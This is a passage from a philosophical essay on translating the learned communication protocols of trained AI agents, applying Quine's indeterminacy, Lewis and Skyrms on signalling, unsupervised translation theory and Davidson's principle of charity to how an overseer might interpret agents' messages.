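A real network may follow a messier rule. It might add up evidence from colour and size, so that a vivid red outweighs a small size but a dull red doesn't. No English word would fit this rule exactly, although the translator could still describe it. The test also rules out only the readings that somebody has thought of. If the red objects in training were also shinier than the blue ones, the translator also needs to test shiny blue objects to tell "red" from "shiny".

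The receiver needs its own test, such as a choice between a small red circle and a large blue one when the message is "ax". The sender may go by colour and the receiver by size. Training would not have discouraged this, because the pair would have picked the right object every time. In that case, "red" describes the sender's use of "a" and "large" describes the receiver's, so no single reading is right for both.

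To find out what "a" already meant, the translator should freeze the networks' weights before running these tests. Otherwise, rewards for the new objects may teach the networks a new use. The frozen sender does what it would have done if someone had shown it a small red circle at the end of training. Quine's stimulus meaning includes responses to stimulations that never occur, so by his standard the test reveals part of what "a" already meant.

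In *An adaptationist criterion for signal meaning*, Franke proposes a definition that supports the opposite conclusion. A message means a certain state only if the sender uses it in that state, this use evolved because of how receivers respond, and the receivers' response evolved because of this use. Franke admits that "evolved because of" is vague, but the definition suits training by reward fairly well. Training never included a small red circle, so the sender's response to one can't have developed because of its effect on the receiver. On this definition, "a" stands only for the two large red objects. "Red" and "large" are two descriptions of the same pair, and whatever the sender does with a small red circle is a new use.

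The agents behave the same way whichever definition we adopt, but Quine's standard is more useful to an overseer because it takes into account what the agents will do when small red objects turn up. It also allows for the fact that two pairs of agents with identical logs can respond differently to the new objects, perhaps because they started from different random weights.

### Report or order?

The message "ax" could mean "The target is a red circle" or "Pick the red circle". The difference matters most when something goes wrong. If the sender sends "ax" when the target is blue, it has made a false statement under the first translation manual and given a bad order under the second.

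In *Convention* (1969), David Lewis had already noticed the ambiguity. According to *Communication and Representation Understood as Sender-Receiver Coordination* (Planer and Godfrey-Smith, 2020), Lewis wanted to defend the idea of conventional meaning against Quine's attack. One of his examples was Paul Revere's lantern code, in which the sexton of a Boston church was to hang one lantern if the British were coming by land and two if by sea. Two lanterns could mean "They are coming by sea" or "Get ready for an attack from the sea".

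Lewis let signals have both indicative and imperative meaning. As Franke explains, the indicative meaning of a message is the set of states in which the sender sends it, and its imperative meaning is the set of acts it triggers. For "ax", these are the red circle and picking the red circle. Lewis also suggested classifying a signal as indicative if the receiver has to deliberate about what to do and the sender doesn't, and as imperative if the sender has to deliberate and the receiver should just comply. If both descriptions fit, the signal is neutral. In the sample protocol, each agent applies a fixed rule and neither obviously deliberates, so "ax" seems to be neutral.

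Brian Skyrms's measure of informational content might seem to offer a more exact test. It compares the probability of each state *t* before and after a message *m*:

I(m) = Σ P(t | m) log₂ [ P(t | m) / P(t) ]

For the target, the result is the 2 bits we already found in "ax". The same formula works for acts. "ax" also raises the probability that the receiver will pick the red circle from 1/4 to 1, and the other three objects contribute nothing to the sum, because their probabilities fall to zero. This gives:

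Information about the pick: 1 × log₂(1 ÷ 1/4) = 2 bits

Skyrms also lists log₂ [ P(t | m) / P(t) ] for each state t, which shows whether message m makes that state more or less likely. For "ax", the list is ⟨2, −∞, −∞, −∞⟩, where −∞ marks an object that the message rules out. The list for the receiver's picks is identical, so this measure doesn't break the tie.

Skyrms (2008), in *Signals*, points out that both quantities are at their maximum whenever communication is perfect, not just in this example. They can also be at their maximum when communication fails completely. A receiver that always picked the target's twin would never earn a reward, yet "ax" would still carry 2 bits about the receiver's pick. Skyrms and Barrett (2019), in *Propositional content in signals*, reserve the term "propositional meaning" for meaning about states. That choice of terminology gives no reason to think that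 "ax" is really a report.

Several philosophers have tried to break the tie by changing the game. *Evolutionary Explanations of Indicatives and Imperatives* (Huttegger 2007) makes deliberation one of the moves. The sender and receiver each decide whether to deliberate, and the state determines which of them should. If a predator is about to strike, they succeed only if the sender deliberates and the receiver acts at once. If the predator is still far off, they succeed only if the sender reports it and the receiver deliberates. Huttegger suggests that vervet monkeys have both kinds of signal. Their leopard alarm resembles an order because other monkeys usually go straight up the trees, while their snake alarm seems more like a report because the others stand up and look around.

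The test of whether the speaker or the listener deliberates is hard to apply to machine protocols. Huttegger counts any mechanism that turns incoming information into an output as deliberation, and both networks have one. A small network may also perform the same amount of calculation for every message. Franke argued in *On assertoric and directive signals and the evolution of dynamic meaning* (2012) that models should instead use the criteria linguists use to distinguish types of clause. Chen (2025), in *Marking Indicatives and Imperatives*, reports Franke's related objection that field linguists don't identify commands by finding out whether the speaker or the listener deliberated.

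Kevin Zollman took a different approach in 2011, using one sender and two receivers who have to act differently. His game has only two states and two acts, but it is easy to adapt. Suppose the first receiver has to pick the target and the second its twin. When the target is the red circle, the sender might send "ax" to both, and the second receiver would have to work out that it should pick the blue circle. The message "ax" then works like a statement, because it shows what the target is but not what a given receiver will pick. Alternatively, the sender might send "ax" to the first receiver and "bx" to the second, and each would pick the object named in its message. In that case "ax" works like a command, because it shows what the receiver will pick, but the target may be either circle, depending on which receiver got the message.

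Private information has the same effect with only one receiver. Suppose a coin toss before each round determines whether the receiver should pick the target or its twin. If only the receiver sees the coin, it responds to "ax" by picking the red circle half the time and the blue circle the other half. The probability of each pick rises from 1/4 to 1/2, so the message carries 2 × 1/2 × log₂(1/2 ÷ 1/4) = 1 bit about the pick. If only the sender sees the coin, it can send "ax" whenever the red circle is the right pick. The receiver then always picks the red circle, but the target is the blue circle half the time.

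| Game | Information in "ax" about the target | Information in "ax" about the pick | Simplest translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample protocol | 2 bits | 2 bits | Statement or command |
| Only the receiver sees the coin | 2 bits | 1 bit | "The target is a red circle." |
| Only the sender sees the coin | 1 bit | 2 bits | "Pick the red circle." |

A determined translator can still avoid the simplest translation. When only the receiver sees the coin, "ax" might be a conditional command to pick the red circle after heads and the blue circle after tails. When only the sender sees it, "ax" might be the statement "The right pick is a red circle."

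Chen finds the same limit in a more elaborate game. The sender sees two features of the situation, and the receiver privately sees a third. One of the features the sender sees determines whether the receiver's private information matters. In some of the codes agents can learn, one part of the message shows whether the receiver can act on the message alone or must also use its own information. Chen reads this part as a marker that distinguishes commands from statements, but accepts that it could instead be a statement about the feature it tracks, in which case every message in the game is a statement.

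The changed games also use new codes. The original receiver has no input for a coin, so an experiment with coins can't show what "ax" meant in the original game. In the sample protocol, "ax" is most plausibly neither a statement nor a command. Huttegger holds that signals in simple games refer to pairs of a state and an act, which ordinary sentences generally don't. English grammar makes the translator choose between "is" and "pick", but nothing in the protocol corresponds to that choice. The best translation may be an exclamation like "Red circle!", similar to a shout of "Snake!"

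### Two symbols or one signal?

In most of the translations so far, "a" and "x" each contribute something to the message. A translator could instead treat "ax" as a single signal made of two marks, in which "a" has no more meaning on its own than "c" has in "cat". The four messages would be translated the same way, but the result would be a list of whole messages rather than a dictionary of symbols.

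Planer and Godfrey-Smith argue that structure in a signal matters only if it affects how agents produce or interpret the signal. To test whether it affects the receiver, the translator has to send something unusual, such as "a" alone, because all four combinations are already in the log and both manuals translate them correctly. A receiver that responds to each symbol separately will choose one of the two red objects and be right half the time. A receiver that recognises only whole messages will have to guess among all four objects and will be right a quarter of the time.

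The receiver in the standard urn model recognises only whole messages, but Freeborn constructs two receivers that can use half a message. The "minimalist" learns only from the individual symbols, while the "generalist" learns from all the information available. LaCroix's *Information and Meaning in the Evolution of Compositional Signals* uses the standard measures of information to argue that syntax alone can't make a code compositional. In a compositional code, the meaning of a message must depend on the meanings of its parts.

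Another test is to leave the blue square out of training and then show it to the sender. If the sender sends "by" and the receiver picks the blue square, the agents have probably learned to use the parts. The translator can also send "xa" instead of "ax" to see whether the receiver uses the order of the symbols. A receiver could ignore order and still do perfectly well, since "a" and "b" never appear in the same position as "x" and "y". Planer and Godfrey-Smith call signals "composite" if they share parts whose order makes no difference, and "combinatorial" if the order matters.

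These tests can settle the question for one agent, but the answer may differ between sender and receiver. The sender chooses one symbol for colour and another for shape, but the receiver may treat the pair as a single signal. In that case, a dictionary would describe how the sender produces messages, and a list would describe how the receiver interprets them.

A code can also have symbols that don't line up with colours and shapes. In the following code, the second symbol depends on both:

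| Object | Message |
|---|---|
| Red circle | ax |
| Red square | ay |
| Blue circle | by |
| Blue square | bx |

Here "x" goes with a circle after "a" and with a square after "b", so by itself it gives no information about shape. A receiver that learns whole messages would do just as well with this code as with the original. Only eight of the 24 possible codes assign one symbol to colour and the other to shape.

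Chen found the same proportion in the game with private information. Eight of the best possible codes have parts that each track one feature, and 16 have what Chen calls "cross-cutting" parts. When simulated agents learned one of these codes, they learned one of the eight only about a third of the time. A translator who sees two-symbol messages about objects with two features therefore shouldn't assume that each symbol stands for one feature, but can check using only a log that includes the situations.

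### Which protocols face Quine's strongest thesis?

A translator can combine these choices, so the numbers of options multiply. If size and colour coincided in training, there are 24 ways to assign reference, four readings of the colour symbol, and a choice between statement and command. That makes 192 manuals that translate the protocol symbol by symbol, and there are more if other properties also coincided with colour. Test objects can reduce the four readings to one, which leaves 48 manuals that all match each message to the same object.

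This result is much weaker than Quine's strongest thesis, that rival manuals can fit all the facts and still disagree about whole sentences. The inscrutability of reference affects even the sample protocol, and would affect any code whose symbols have separate meanings. But whole messages in the sample protocol behave like Quine's observation sentences, because the message sent depends only on the object in front of the sender. The translator can list the situations that prompt each message and test the list for errors.

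Quine's argument from above concerned sentences like those of his foreign physicist, which are connected to observation only through a larger body of theory. Messages become more like these sentences when they depend on memory, plans or models of other agents. Suppose the sender watches a long series of objects and sends "ax" if red circles have been the most common. The receiver must then bet on the next object. One manual translates "ax" as "Red circles have been the most common", and another as "The next object will be a red circle". These two translations can differ in truth value, unlike "The target is a red circle" and "The target's twin is a blue circle".

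Following a long run of red circles with a blue square would not refute the forecasting manual. If the sender still sends "ax" after the run, the statement about the past is true and the forecast is false, but forecasts are sometimes wrong. The small red circle was a better test. If the sender responds to it with "bx", a translator who insists that "a" means "red" has to say that the sender mistook the colour of an object directly in front of it. But even a complete log of everything the sender has seen would fit both the forecasting manual and the manual about the past. To choose between them, the translator needs some idea of how often the sender is likely to be wrong, and about what.

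Agents that influence one another raise a similar problem. Skyrms and Barrett discuss experiments in which low-ranking capuchin monkeys gave predator alarms when there was no predator. Higher-ranking monkeys nearby fled about 40% of the time, and the caller could then take their food. Some of the calls are false if the call means "There is a predator", but they may all be true if it means "There is a predator or I want your food".

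Skyrms and Barrett choose the first translation because they take a signal's content from situations in which sender and receiver have common interests. They argue that the second would make false signals impossible, and that the same approach to human conversation would erase the distinction between what people say and what they reveal by saying it. They also doubt that there has to be a single account of content that is right in every detail. An overseer of trained agents can tell from the reward when the agents' interests coincide, but still has to decide whether those cases fix what a message means, and so whether a misleading message counts as a lie.

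## Can message patterns alone single out a translation?

Suppose the translator has only the agents' messages, without the record of what the agents saw and did, and some English text that has no connection with the messages, such as a warehouse's stock notes, each of which names one coloured shape. The translator can then compare only how often each symbol or word occurs, and with which others. Machine translation without parallel text starts from evidence like this, and it has succeeded between human languages such as English and French. For a machine protocol, it can succeed only if exactly one dictionary fits the patterns, a property statisticians call identifiability.

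### Eight dictionaries for one code

Suppose the translator has already guessed that, in the sample protocol, one position in the message is for colour and the other for shape. The first position could be for colour or shape, either colour symbol could mean "red", and either shape symbol could mean "circle", so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible dictionaries. If the sender sees all four objects equally often, and the stock notes mention all four equally often, then all eight dictionaries turn the messages into text with the same frequencies as the notes, and collecting more messages wouldn't help the translator choose between them.

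These eight dictionaries give different predictions about which object the receiver will pick, whereas the eight among the proxy-function manuals all gave the same prediction. In one of these, "ax" means that the target is a red circle, and in another it means that the target is a blue square. Seven of these eight are false, and anyone who could see the sender's objects would find that out within a few rounds.

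Uneven frequencies can single out one dictionary. Suppose 70% of the objects are red and 60% are circles, independently, and the same is true in the stock notes. Then "a" fills the first position 70% of the time and "b" 30%, while "x" fills the second 60% of the time and "y" 40%. These four frequencies are all different, so only one dictionary matches them. Under its closest rival, in which "a" means "circle" and "x" means "red", "ay" would make up 18% of messages and "bx" 28%. The true figures are 28% and 18%. Chance could hide the difference in 100 messages, but in 1,000 the translator should see about 280 of "ay" and 180 of "bx".

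| Objects the sender sees (and the notes mention) | Dictionaries that fit |
|---|---|
| All four equally often | 8 |
| Half red and half circles, but 80% of red objects are circles and 80% of blue ones are squares | 4 |
| 70% red and 70% circles, independently | 2 |
| No blue squares, the other three equally often | 2 |
| 70% red and 60% circles, independently | 1 |

*More Data Cannot Break a Symmetry* (2026) proves the general rule for two systems that respond to the same items. Let D¹(i, j) be how differently the first system responds to items i and j, and D² the same for the second. The best match is the permutation π that minimises

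L(π) = Σ [ D¹(i, j) − D²(π(i), π(j)) ]²

If some relabelling σ leaves every entry of D¹ unchanged, then applying σ before π gives the same L as π alone, so neither more data nor a better algorithm can separate the two matches. In the sample protocol, if we measure the distance between two objects by the number of properties in which they differ, the objects are arranged like the corners of a square, with the red circle diagonally opposite the blue square. The eight dictionaries correspond to the eight rotations and reflections of this arrangement.

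Exact symmetry is unusual, though. *Identifiable alignment of unpaired representations* (2026) uses points on a sphere to show why. If the points are spread evenly, any rotation preserves both their distribution and the distances between them. If there are two dense patches of different sizes, only a reflection still does so, and a third patch off the mirror plane rules that out too. The paper shows that uniqueness holds "generically", meaning for all but exceptional distributions. But an experimenter who shows the agents every colour and shape equally often creates one of these exceptions. Nearly symmetrical distributions are also difficult in practice, because noise can hide the small differences that would distinguish the possible alignments.

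A unique match can also be wrong. Suppose the warehouse stocks 70% blue items and 60% circles. The most frequent colour word is now "blue", so the translator pairs it with "a". Again only one dictionary fits, and it fits perfectly, but it gets the colour wrong in every message.

### Order and disorder depend on the description

We reached the count of eight by assuming that the symbols stand for colour and shape. We can call an object "matched" if it is a red circle or a blue square, and "mixed" if it is a red square or a blue circle. Any two of the three properties (colour, shape and matching) are enough to identify an object, so we could describe the four objects by colour and matching without mentioning shape.

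| Object | Matching | Sample protocol | Second code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red circle | matched | ax | ax |
| Red square | mixed | ay | ay |
| Blue circle | mixed | bx | by |
| Blue square | matched | by | bx |

The second code is the irregular one from the previous section. It is regular in terms of colour and matching, because "x" means "matched" and "y" means "mixed". The sample protocol is irregular in these terms, because its "x" goes with matched objects after "a" and mixed ones after "b". Each of the 24 possible codes is regular under exactly one pair of properties, with eight codes for each pair.

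Measures of structure also depend on which features we use to describe the objects. Topographic similarity, a common measure, is the correlation between the distances among objects and the distances among their messages. If we count differences in colour and shape, it is 1 for the sample protocol and −0.5 for the second code. If we count differences in colour and matching instead, the two scores swap.

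"Matched" may seem an artificial property because English speakers have little use for it, but the agents might sort objects differently. Uneven frequencies give a translator some reason to prefer colour and shape, if the translator expects a code's basic properties to vary independently. When colour and shape are independent, with 70% of objects red and 60% circles, colour and matching are not independent: 42% of objects are both red and matched, when independence would give 37.8%. With equal frequencies, all three pairs of properties are independent, so the translator no longer has this reason to prefer colour and shape.

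The choice of software can also affect what grammar is found. Van der Wal and colleagues used two parsing programs to look for grammar in learned codes. One has built-in assumptions about human language, such as that a few words are very common, and the other tends to divide everything into pairs. On artificial languages with a known grammar, the first program found all the word classes, but the second found only half of them in the most complex case.

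### A theory of translation without parallel text

These examples are tiny, and a richer language might leave fewer ties. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2022), in *A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication*, analysed when such translation could work for animals such as sperm whales. They don't assume that whales discuss the same subjects as English writers, or with the same frequencies. Instead, they assume access to a prior, ρ, which gives each English text a score for how plausible it would be as a translation. A language model can supply the scores. Given messages x₁ to xₘ and a set Θ of candidate translators, the method picks the translator *f* whose translations are the most plausible overall, which means the one that minimises

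Σ log [ 1 / ρ(f(xᵢ)) ]

The theory assumes that there is a correct translator, the one that a mermaid fluent in both languages would use. It also assumes that this translator is in Θ, that it never gives two messages the same translation, and that the prior never rules out a correct translation. Quine would reject the first assumption, so the theory can't be used against him. It describes when message patterns would lead to the correct translation, if there is one.

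In the paper's main model, the two languages share some "common nonsense". A random fraction α of all texts is absurd to both whales and people, such as "I died 3 times tomorrow", so whales never say them and the prior rules them out. The texts that whales do produce are all equally likely, so their frequencies give no clues. The only sign of a bad translator is then that it turns some real messages into nonsense.

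Suppose a translator is wrong about a share ε of messages. Each new message exposes it with probability of about αε, so it survives m messages with probability of about e^(−αεm). To eliminate every translator this bad from a set of |Θ| candidates, αεm has to be larger than about ln |Θ|. This is the idea behind their bound, which holds with at least 99% probability:

error = O( ln |Θ| / (α × min(m, |T|)) )

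The error is the share of messages that the chosen translator gets wrong, |T| is the number of different texts in the whales' language, and O(…) omits a constant factor. More messages help until the translator has seen everything the whales can say, so a larger language also helps. Having more candidate translators makes the bound weaker. Goldwasser and colleagues also prove a nearly matching lower bound by constructing cases with ambiguities that no method can resolve.

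The sample protocol fails this test. With eight dictionaries, four messages and α = 1/2, the formula gives 2.08 ÷ 2, or 1.04, before including the constant. An error can't exceed 1, so the bound guarantees nothing. The protocol also has no nonsensical combinations that could rule out dictionaries, because all four combinations occur. If blue squares never occurred, only dictionaries that translate the missing message "by" as "blue square" would fit, which is why the earlier table lists two dictionaries for that case instead of eight.

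A richer language is easier to translate because a mistake has more chances to produce false statements elsewhere. A translator that turns "reef" into "ocean basin", for example, will eventually describe sea turtles living in the deep basin, where there are none.

Swapping "left" and "right" throughout might make hardly any translation less plausible, so the mistake could go unnoticed. Goldwasser and colleagues accept that only supervision can resolve some ambiguities of this kind. In a second model, where each text describes which animal eats which, part of the error bound doesn't shrink as the translator collects more messages. Two groups of animals may have the same pattern of who eats whom, in which case the translator couldn't tell them apart from the texts.

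### Translating game protocols into English

Levy, Paradise and colleagues (2025) applied this kind of translation to machine protocols in *Unsupervised Translation of Emergent Communication*. They trained pairs of agents on a game in which the sender described a photograph in six symbols from a vocabulary of 64, and the receiver had to find it among ten. The game had four versions, which differed in how they chose the other nine photographs. If the sender described a giraffe, the other nine could be random photographs, other giraffes ("category"), other animals ("supercategory"), or photographs from nine different categories ("inter-category").

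They then trained a translation system on the messages and on English captions, without telling it which caption went with which message. The system started from a language model trained on English and learned partly by back-translation, in which it translates a text into the other language and back, then adjusts itself to recover the original. This is a useful check against losing information, but it can't show which of our eight dictionaries is right. If the system translates "ax" as "blue square" and "blue square" back as "ax", it recovers the original whether or not "ax" means "blue square".

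Levy and colleagues scored each translation against five human captions of the photograph the sender had seen. BLEU measures the overlap in words and short phrases, on a scale from 0 to 100. The CLIP score is another model's estimate of how well the translation fits the photograph.

| Source of the messages | Receiver's accuracy | BLEU | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random game | 80.2% | 6.85 | 0.183 |
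| Category game | 70.5% | 7.41 | 0.180 |
| Supercategory game | 77.4% | 6.08 | 0.176 |
| Inter-category game | 78.4% | 9.21 | 0.191 |
| Untrained agents | 13.6% | 0.07 | 0.151 |

All four trained codes scored far better than messages from untrained agents, so the translations do contain information about the photographs, but not very much. Human captions had a CLIP score of 0.29, and even the inter-category translations were less than a third of the way from the untrained agents' score to that. A harder comparison would pair each photograph with the translation of a message about a different photograph, because a fluent but irrelevant caption can raise the score somewhat just by sounding like a caption.

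BLEU also penalizes the errors that matter here only lightly. In one of the best-scoring examples, the human caption described a woman on a court with a tennis racket, and the translation got nearly every word right but changed the woman to a man. When Levy and colleagues tried the same system on Chinese captions, it scored only 5.65 BLEU and translated a sentence about two zebras strolling on grassland as "A herd of elephants walking across a lush green field." The Chinese sentence has a good English translation, so a low score doesn't show that no good translation exists.

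A high BLEU score doesn't show that only one translation is possible. Levy and colleagues suspect that agents in the category game used features such as camera angle, background and object size, since naming the animal would not help when every photograph shows a giraffe. Yet that game had the second-highest BLEU score. If a symbol goes with a green background, and giraffes usually stand in front of one, then translating the symbol as "giraffe" will often match the human caption. Translating it as "green background" might describe the code more accurately but get a lower score.

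Levy and colleagues also compared codes from different training runs of the same game. How well the system translated the message for a photograph in one code had almost no correlation with how well it translated the message for the same photograph in another. They conclude that each run develops its own code, which agrees with the earlier finding that partners from different runs rarely understand each other. Testing whether a single code has only one translation would require training the translation system repeatedly on the same messages and checking whether it produces the same dictionary each time.

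The English text in this experiment consisted of captions for the same collection of photographs, which already narrowed down what the messages might be about. An overseer who knows which data the agents trained on could often get the same advantage, but not when the agents communicate about their own plans.

### Matching embeddings without pairs

The strongest evidence that patterns can pick out one match comes from text embeddings. A text embedding is a list of numbers that a model assigns to a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Two models usually assign completely different numbers to the same text. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a network to convert one model's embeddings into another's, using a million texts for each model and no text in common. In 82% to 100% of cases, depending on the pair of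 models, the converted embedding was closer to the second model's embedding of the same text than to any of 8,191 others.

With so many candidates, luck cannot explain these results. The distribution of English texts must be asymmetric enough to rule out any large symmetry that could have led the method to a wrong match. But the match was less reliable on unfamiliar material. On medical records, accuracy fell to 1% for one pair of models. It stayed at 100% for another pair, though those two models had such similar embeddings that ordinary text needed no conversion. Jha and colleagues also had to keep the best of several training runs, because this kind of training is unstable.

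Both models in each pair had learned from human text, so they had much in common before anyone tried to match them. Language models that exchange internal vectors also share this background, so the result is encouraging in their case. It is weak evidence about networks trained only on coloured shapes or blobs of noise.

### Does plausibility discover meaning or impose it?

All these methods need an assumption about what the messages are likely to be about. Goldwasser and colleagues show how much this assumption matters. GPT-3, an early language model, assigned "I just ate a giant cheeseburger" about 13 times the probability of "I just ate a giant squid". When they put "A sperm whale said:" before each sentence, the squid sentence became more than 5,000 times as likely as the cheeseburger one. The second assumption is clearly better, but we know that because biologists have studied what whales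 eat.

A prior can help discover meaning when it contains true information about the speakers' world. Turtles live on reefs whether the speakers are whales or people, so a translator who relies on that fact is using real evidence. But the stock notes with too many blue items were also a prior, and they led the translator to give "a" the wrong meaning. The messages were the same in both cases and fit equally well, so the translator couldn't have noticed the mistake from the patterns alone.

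Machine protocols are especially exposed to this, because agents may communicate about things that people never write about. Goldwasser and colleagues allow their mermaid to write "something about echolocation" when English has no suitable words. In practice, a system that has learned to produce captions can't do this, and will probably produce a caption whatever the message carries. A prior also favours ordinary messages over strange ones, and the strange ones may be what an overseer most needs to find.

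Checking whether the translated English makes sense catches only some errors. Paradise, Gruber and Kalai (2025), in *On Non-interactive Evaluation of Animal Communication Translators*, propose translating a conversation turn by turn and testing whether the result makes more sense in its original order than in a shuffled one. In their experiments on human and constructed languages, this test agreed closely with scores based on known translations. It should catch a translator that makes up each turn separately, but not one that swaps "left" and "right" throughout, because the conversation would remain just as coherent. Goldwasser and colleagues describe a harder case, in which two beings talk through a faulty translator and both find the conversation natural.

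So the translator needs a reason from outside the messages to expect the agents to say what people would find plausible. Davidson argued that an interpreter of human speakers must make a similar assumption before interpretation can begin.

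## How does Davidson's principle of charity narrow the choice?

Davidson made the assumption because, as he pointed out in "Radical Interpretation" (1973), what people say depends both on what their words mean and on what they believe. When Kurt, a German speaker, looks out of the window and says "Es regnet", he says it because the sentence means that it is raining and because he believes that it is. An interpreter who knew either the meaning or the belief could work out the other, but a radical interpreter starts out knowing neither.

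An interpreter cannot work out all of Kurt's beliefs before understanding his words. Kurt's actions can reveal simple beliefs, such as that there is food in the cupboard, but nobody could tell from silent behaviour whether he believes that it is raining, that the drought is over or that the forecast was wrong. Davidson (1974), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, concludes that a theory has to explain belief and meaning together, using evidence that assumes neither.

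### Holding a sentence true

Davidson chose as evidence the attitude of holding a sentence true, which is close to Quine's assent. An interpreter can know that Kurt holds "Es regnet" true without knowing what the sentence means or which belief it expresses. Kurt holds it true because of both what it means in his language and what he believes.

Quine's linguist would pair "Es regnet" with an English sentence. Davidson wanted more than a pairing, because someone could know that a Finnish sentence translates a Turkish one and understand neither. His interpreter instead states the conditions under which the foreign sentence is true. For this he borrowed Tarski's definition of truth, which derives the truth conditions of sentences from rules about their parts. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* illustrates the method with rules like these:

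- "Schnee" refers to snow.
- "ist weiss" is true of a thing if and only if that thing is white.
- A name followed by a predicate makes a true sentence if and only if the predicate is true of what the name refers to.

It follows that "Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if snow is white. A conclusion of this form is called a T-sentence. A limited set of rules can produce a T-sentence for every sentence of a language, including those nobody has yet spoken.

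Tarski required the words after "if and only if" to translate the original sentence. Davidson couldn't require that, because he wanted to explain translation, so he asked only that the T-sentences be true. This seems too weak, because "'Schnee ist weiss' is true if and only if grass is green" is also true, given that snow is white and grass is green. Davidson replied that an interpreter would have to derive this T-sentence from rules about the words, perhaps one on which "Schnee" refers to grass, and that such a rule would fail when somebody pointed at snow and said "Das ist Schnee". T-sentences must also hold as laws, and this one doesn't, because if snow were grey, "Schnee ist weiss" would be false even if grass were still green.

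Davidson's own example of how evidence supports a T-sentence has three steps:

1. Kurt holds "Es regnet" true at noon on Saturday, and it is raining near him at the time.
2. After many similar observations, the interpreter concludes that German speakers hold "Es regnet" true when, and only when, it is raining near them.
3. The interpreter concludes that "Es regnet", spoken by a German speaker, is true if and only if it is raining near the speaker at that time.

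The last step replaces "holds true" with "is true". This replacement is reasonable only if German speakers are usually right about whether it is raining near them. That assumption is part of the principle of charity.

### What charity adds

The principle requires an interpreter to read speakers as largely consistent and largely right about their surroundings. Davidson applied the demand for consistency first. The interpreter identifies words for "not", "and", "all", "some" and "is the same as" by looking for sentences that everyone accepts whatever happens, and for patterns in which accepting some sentences leads speakers to accept others. Quine thought that his tests could identify only the simplest of these words. Davidson assumed that speakers reason by the same basic logic as the interpreter, which leaves fewer ways to divide their sentences into parts. The interpreter then turns to sentences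 like "Es regnet" ("It is raining"), which speakers accept at some times and reject at others, and leaves until last the sentences on which speakers disagree or whose acceptance has no clear connection with their surroundings.

The demand that speakers be right about their surroundings can rule out a reading that fits everything Kurt says. Suppose he holds "Es regnet" true whenever it rains, and an eccentric interpreter reverses both the meaning of the sentence and the belief behind it:

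| | Ordinary reading | Reversed reading |
|---|---|---|
| "Es regnet" means | It is raining. | It is dry. |
| Kurt's belief when it rains | It is raining. | It is dry. |
| What he says when it rains | "Es regnet" | "Es regnet" |
| Is he right? | Yes | No |

The reversed reading explains each utterance just as well, so listening to more of them wouldn't help. But it makes Kurt wrong about the weather every time, although he has good eyesight and is standing at the window. An interpreter who follows the principle of charity therefore chooses the ordinary reading.

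Davidson argued that it makes no sense to suppose Kurt is really that confused. To be wrong about rain, a person needs many true beliefs about it, such as that it falls from clouds and makes things wet. If Kurt lacked those beliefs too under the reversed reading, it would no longer be clear that his mistake was about rain. Davidson wrote that charity is "not an option", because "there are no mistakes to make" until the interpreter has matched most of a speaker's sentences with truths.

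Using charity differs from preferring translations that sound plausible in English. That preference led the translator with the misleading stock notes to give "a" the wrong meaning. An interpreter using charity would check what the speaker says against the speaker's surroundings, and would see within a few rounds that "a" goes with red. The interpreter therefore needs a record of the speaker's situations to compare with the message log.

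Davidson also disagreed with Quine about what speakers respond to. Quine's stimulus meaning doesn't distinguish a rabbit from a convincing dummy, but Davidson's T-sentence mentions the rabbit itself. An interpreter can then say that a speaker who assents to "Gavagai?" in front of the dummy has made an understandable mistake.

Charity doesn't rule out reinterpreting a language with a proxy function, which preserves the truth conditions of every sentence and so makes speakers right exactly as often as the ordinary reading does. Davidson accepted that reference remains inscrutable. Charity also doesn't rule out Massey's manual, which interprets speakers who seem to assert truths as denying falsehoods, because they are still right every time. Davidson's starting assumption does rule out this manual, since he assumes that an interpreter can recognise when a speaker holds a sentence true. If George's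 objection to Quine's notion of assent is correct, that assumption needs more defence than Davidson gave it.

### Adding preferences and choices

Kurt takes an umbrella when it rains, but this doesn't rule out the reversed reading. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* explains that Davidson thought it takes both a belief and a desire to explain an action. For example, someone flips a switch because they want light and believe that the switch will turn it on. The eccentric interpreter can therefore reverse a desire too, and claim that Kurt believes it is dry and likes carrying an umbrella on dry days. The problem now has three unknowns: what Kurt means, what he believes and what he wants.

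Davidson had worked on decision theory in the 1950s, so he knew how to infer beliefs and desires from choices between gambles. That method assumes the experimenter knows how the subject understands the gambles, so it needs some knowledge of meaning, just as interpretation needs some knowledge of belief. Davidson tried to solve both problems together in "Toward a Unified Theory of Meaning and Action" (1980), where the basic evidence becomes a speaker's preference that one sentence be true rather than another. An interpreter could know that Kurt prefers the truth of "Es regnet" to that of "Es schneit" without understanding either sentence. Gross's *Davidson, first-person authority, and the evidence for semantics* summarizes Davidson's evidence as what a speaker "holds true, or prefers true".

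Davidson used a version of decision theory by the American philosopher Richard Jeffrey. It assigns each sentence a probability, which measures how strongly the person believes it, and a desirability, which measures how welcome its truth would be. The interpreter starts by looking for logical connectives. If Kurt's preferences among compound sentences follow the pattern that the theory predicts for "not both", the interpreter has found an expression from which "not", "and" and "or" can be built. The interpreter can then identify sentences that are true whatever happens. Their truth is no news to Kurt, so they get a desirability of zero.

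A sentence *s* and its negation cover every possibility, so their desirabilities, weighted by probability, must average out at that same zero:

P(s) × D(s) + [1 − P(s)] × D(not s) = 0

Solving for the probability gives:

P(s) = D(not s) / [D(not s) − D(s)]

Suppose Kurt has a vegetable garden, and his preferences give "Es regnet" a desirability of 3 and its negation −1. The formula gives −1 ÷ (−1 − 3), so his probability for the sentence is 1/4. The interpreter has measured how strongly Kurt believes the sentence without knowing what it means. If the probability rises to nearly 1 whenever drops hit the window, that suggests a T-sentence about rain. The interpreter can also observe which sentences raise or lower the probabilities of others, which helps in interpreting sentences that aren't about anything in view.

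The calculation doesn't replace charity. It measures Kurt's belief in "Es regnet" whatever the sentence means, so the eccentric interpreter could still hold that drops on the window convince him that it is dry. But the reversed reading now has to explain the umbrella, the garden and the washing that Kurt brings indoors, and each explanation attributes a stranger desire to him. An interpreter therefore has to be charitable about desires as well as beliefs. Kurt's preferences also have to be consistent enough to fit Jeffrey's theory at all. (David Lewis's alternative version of radical interpretation, from 1974, starts from all the physical facts about a speaker.)

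### Which mistakes should an interpreter allow?

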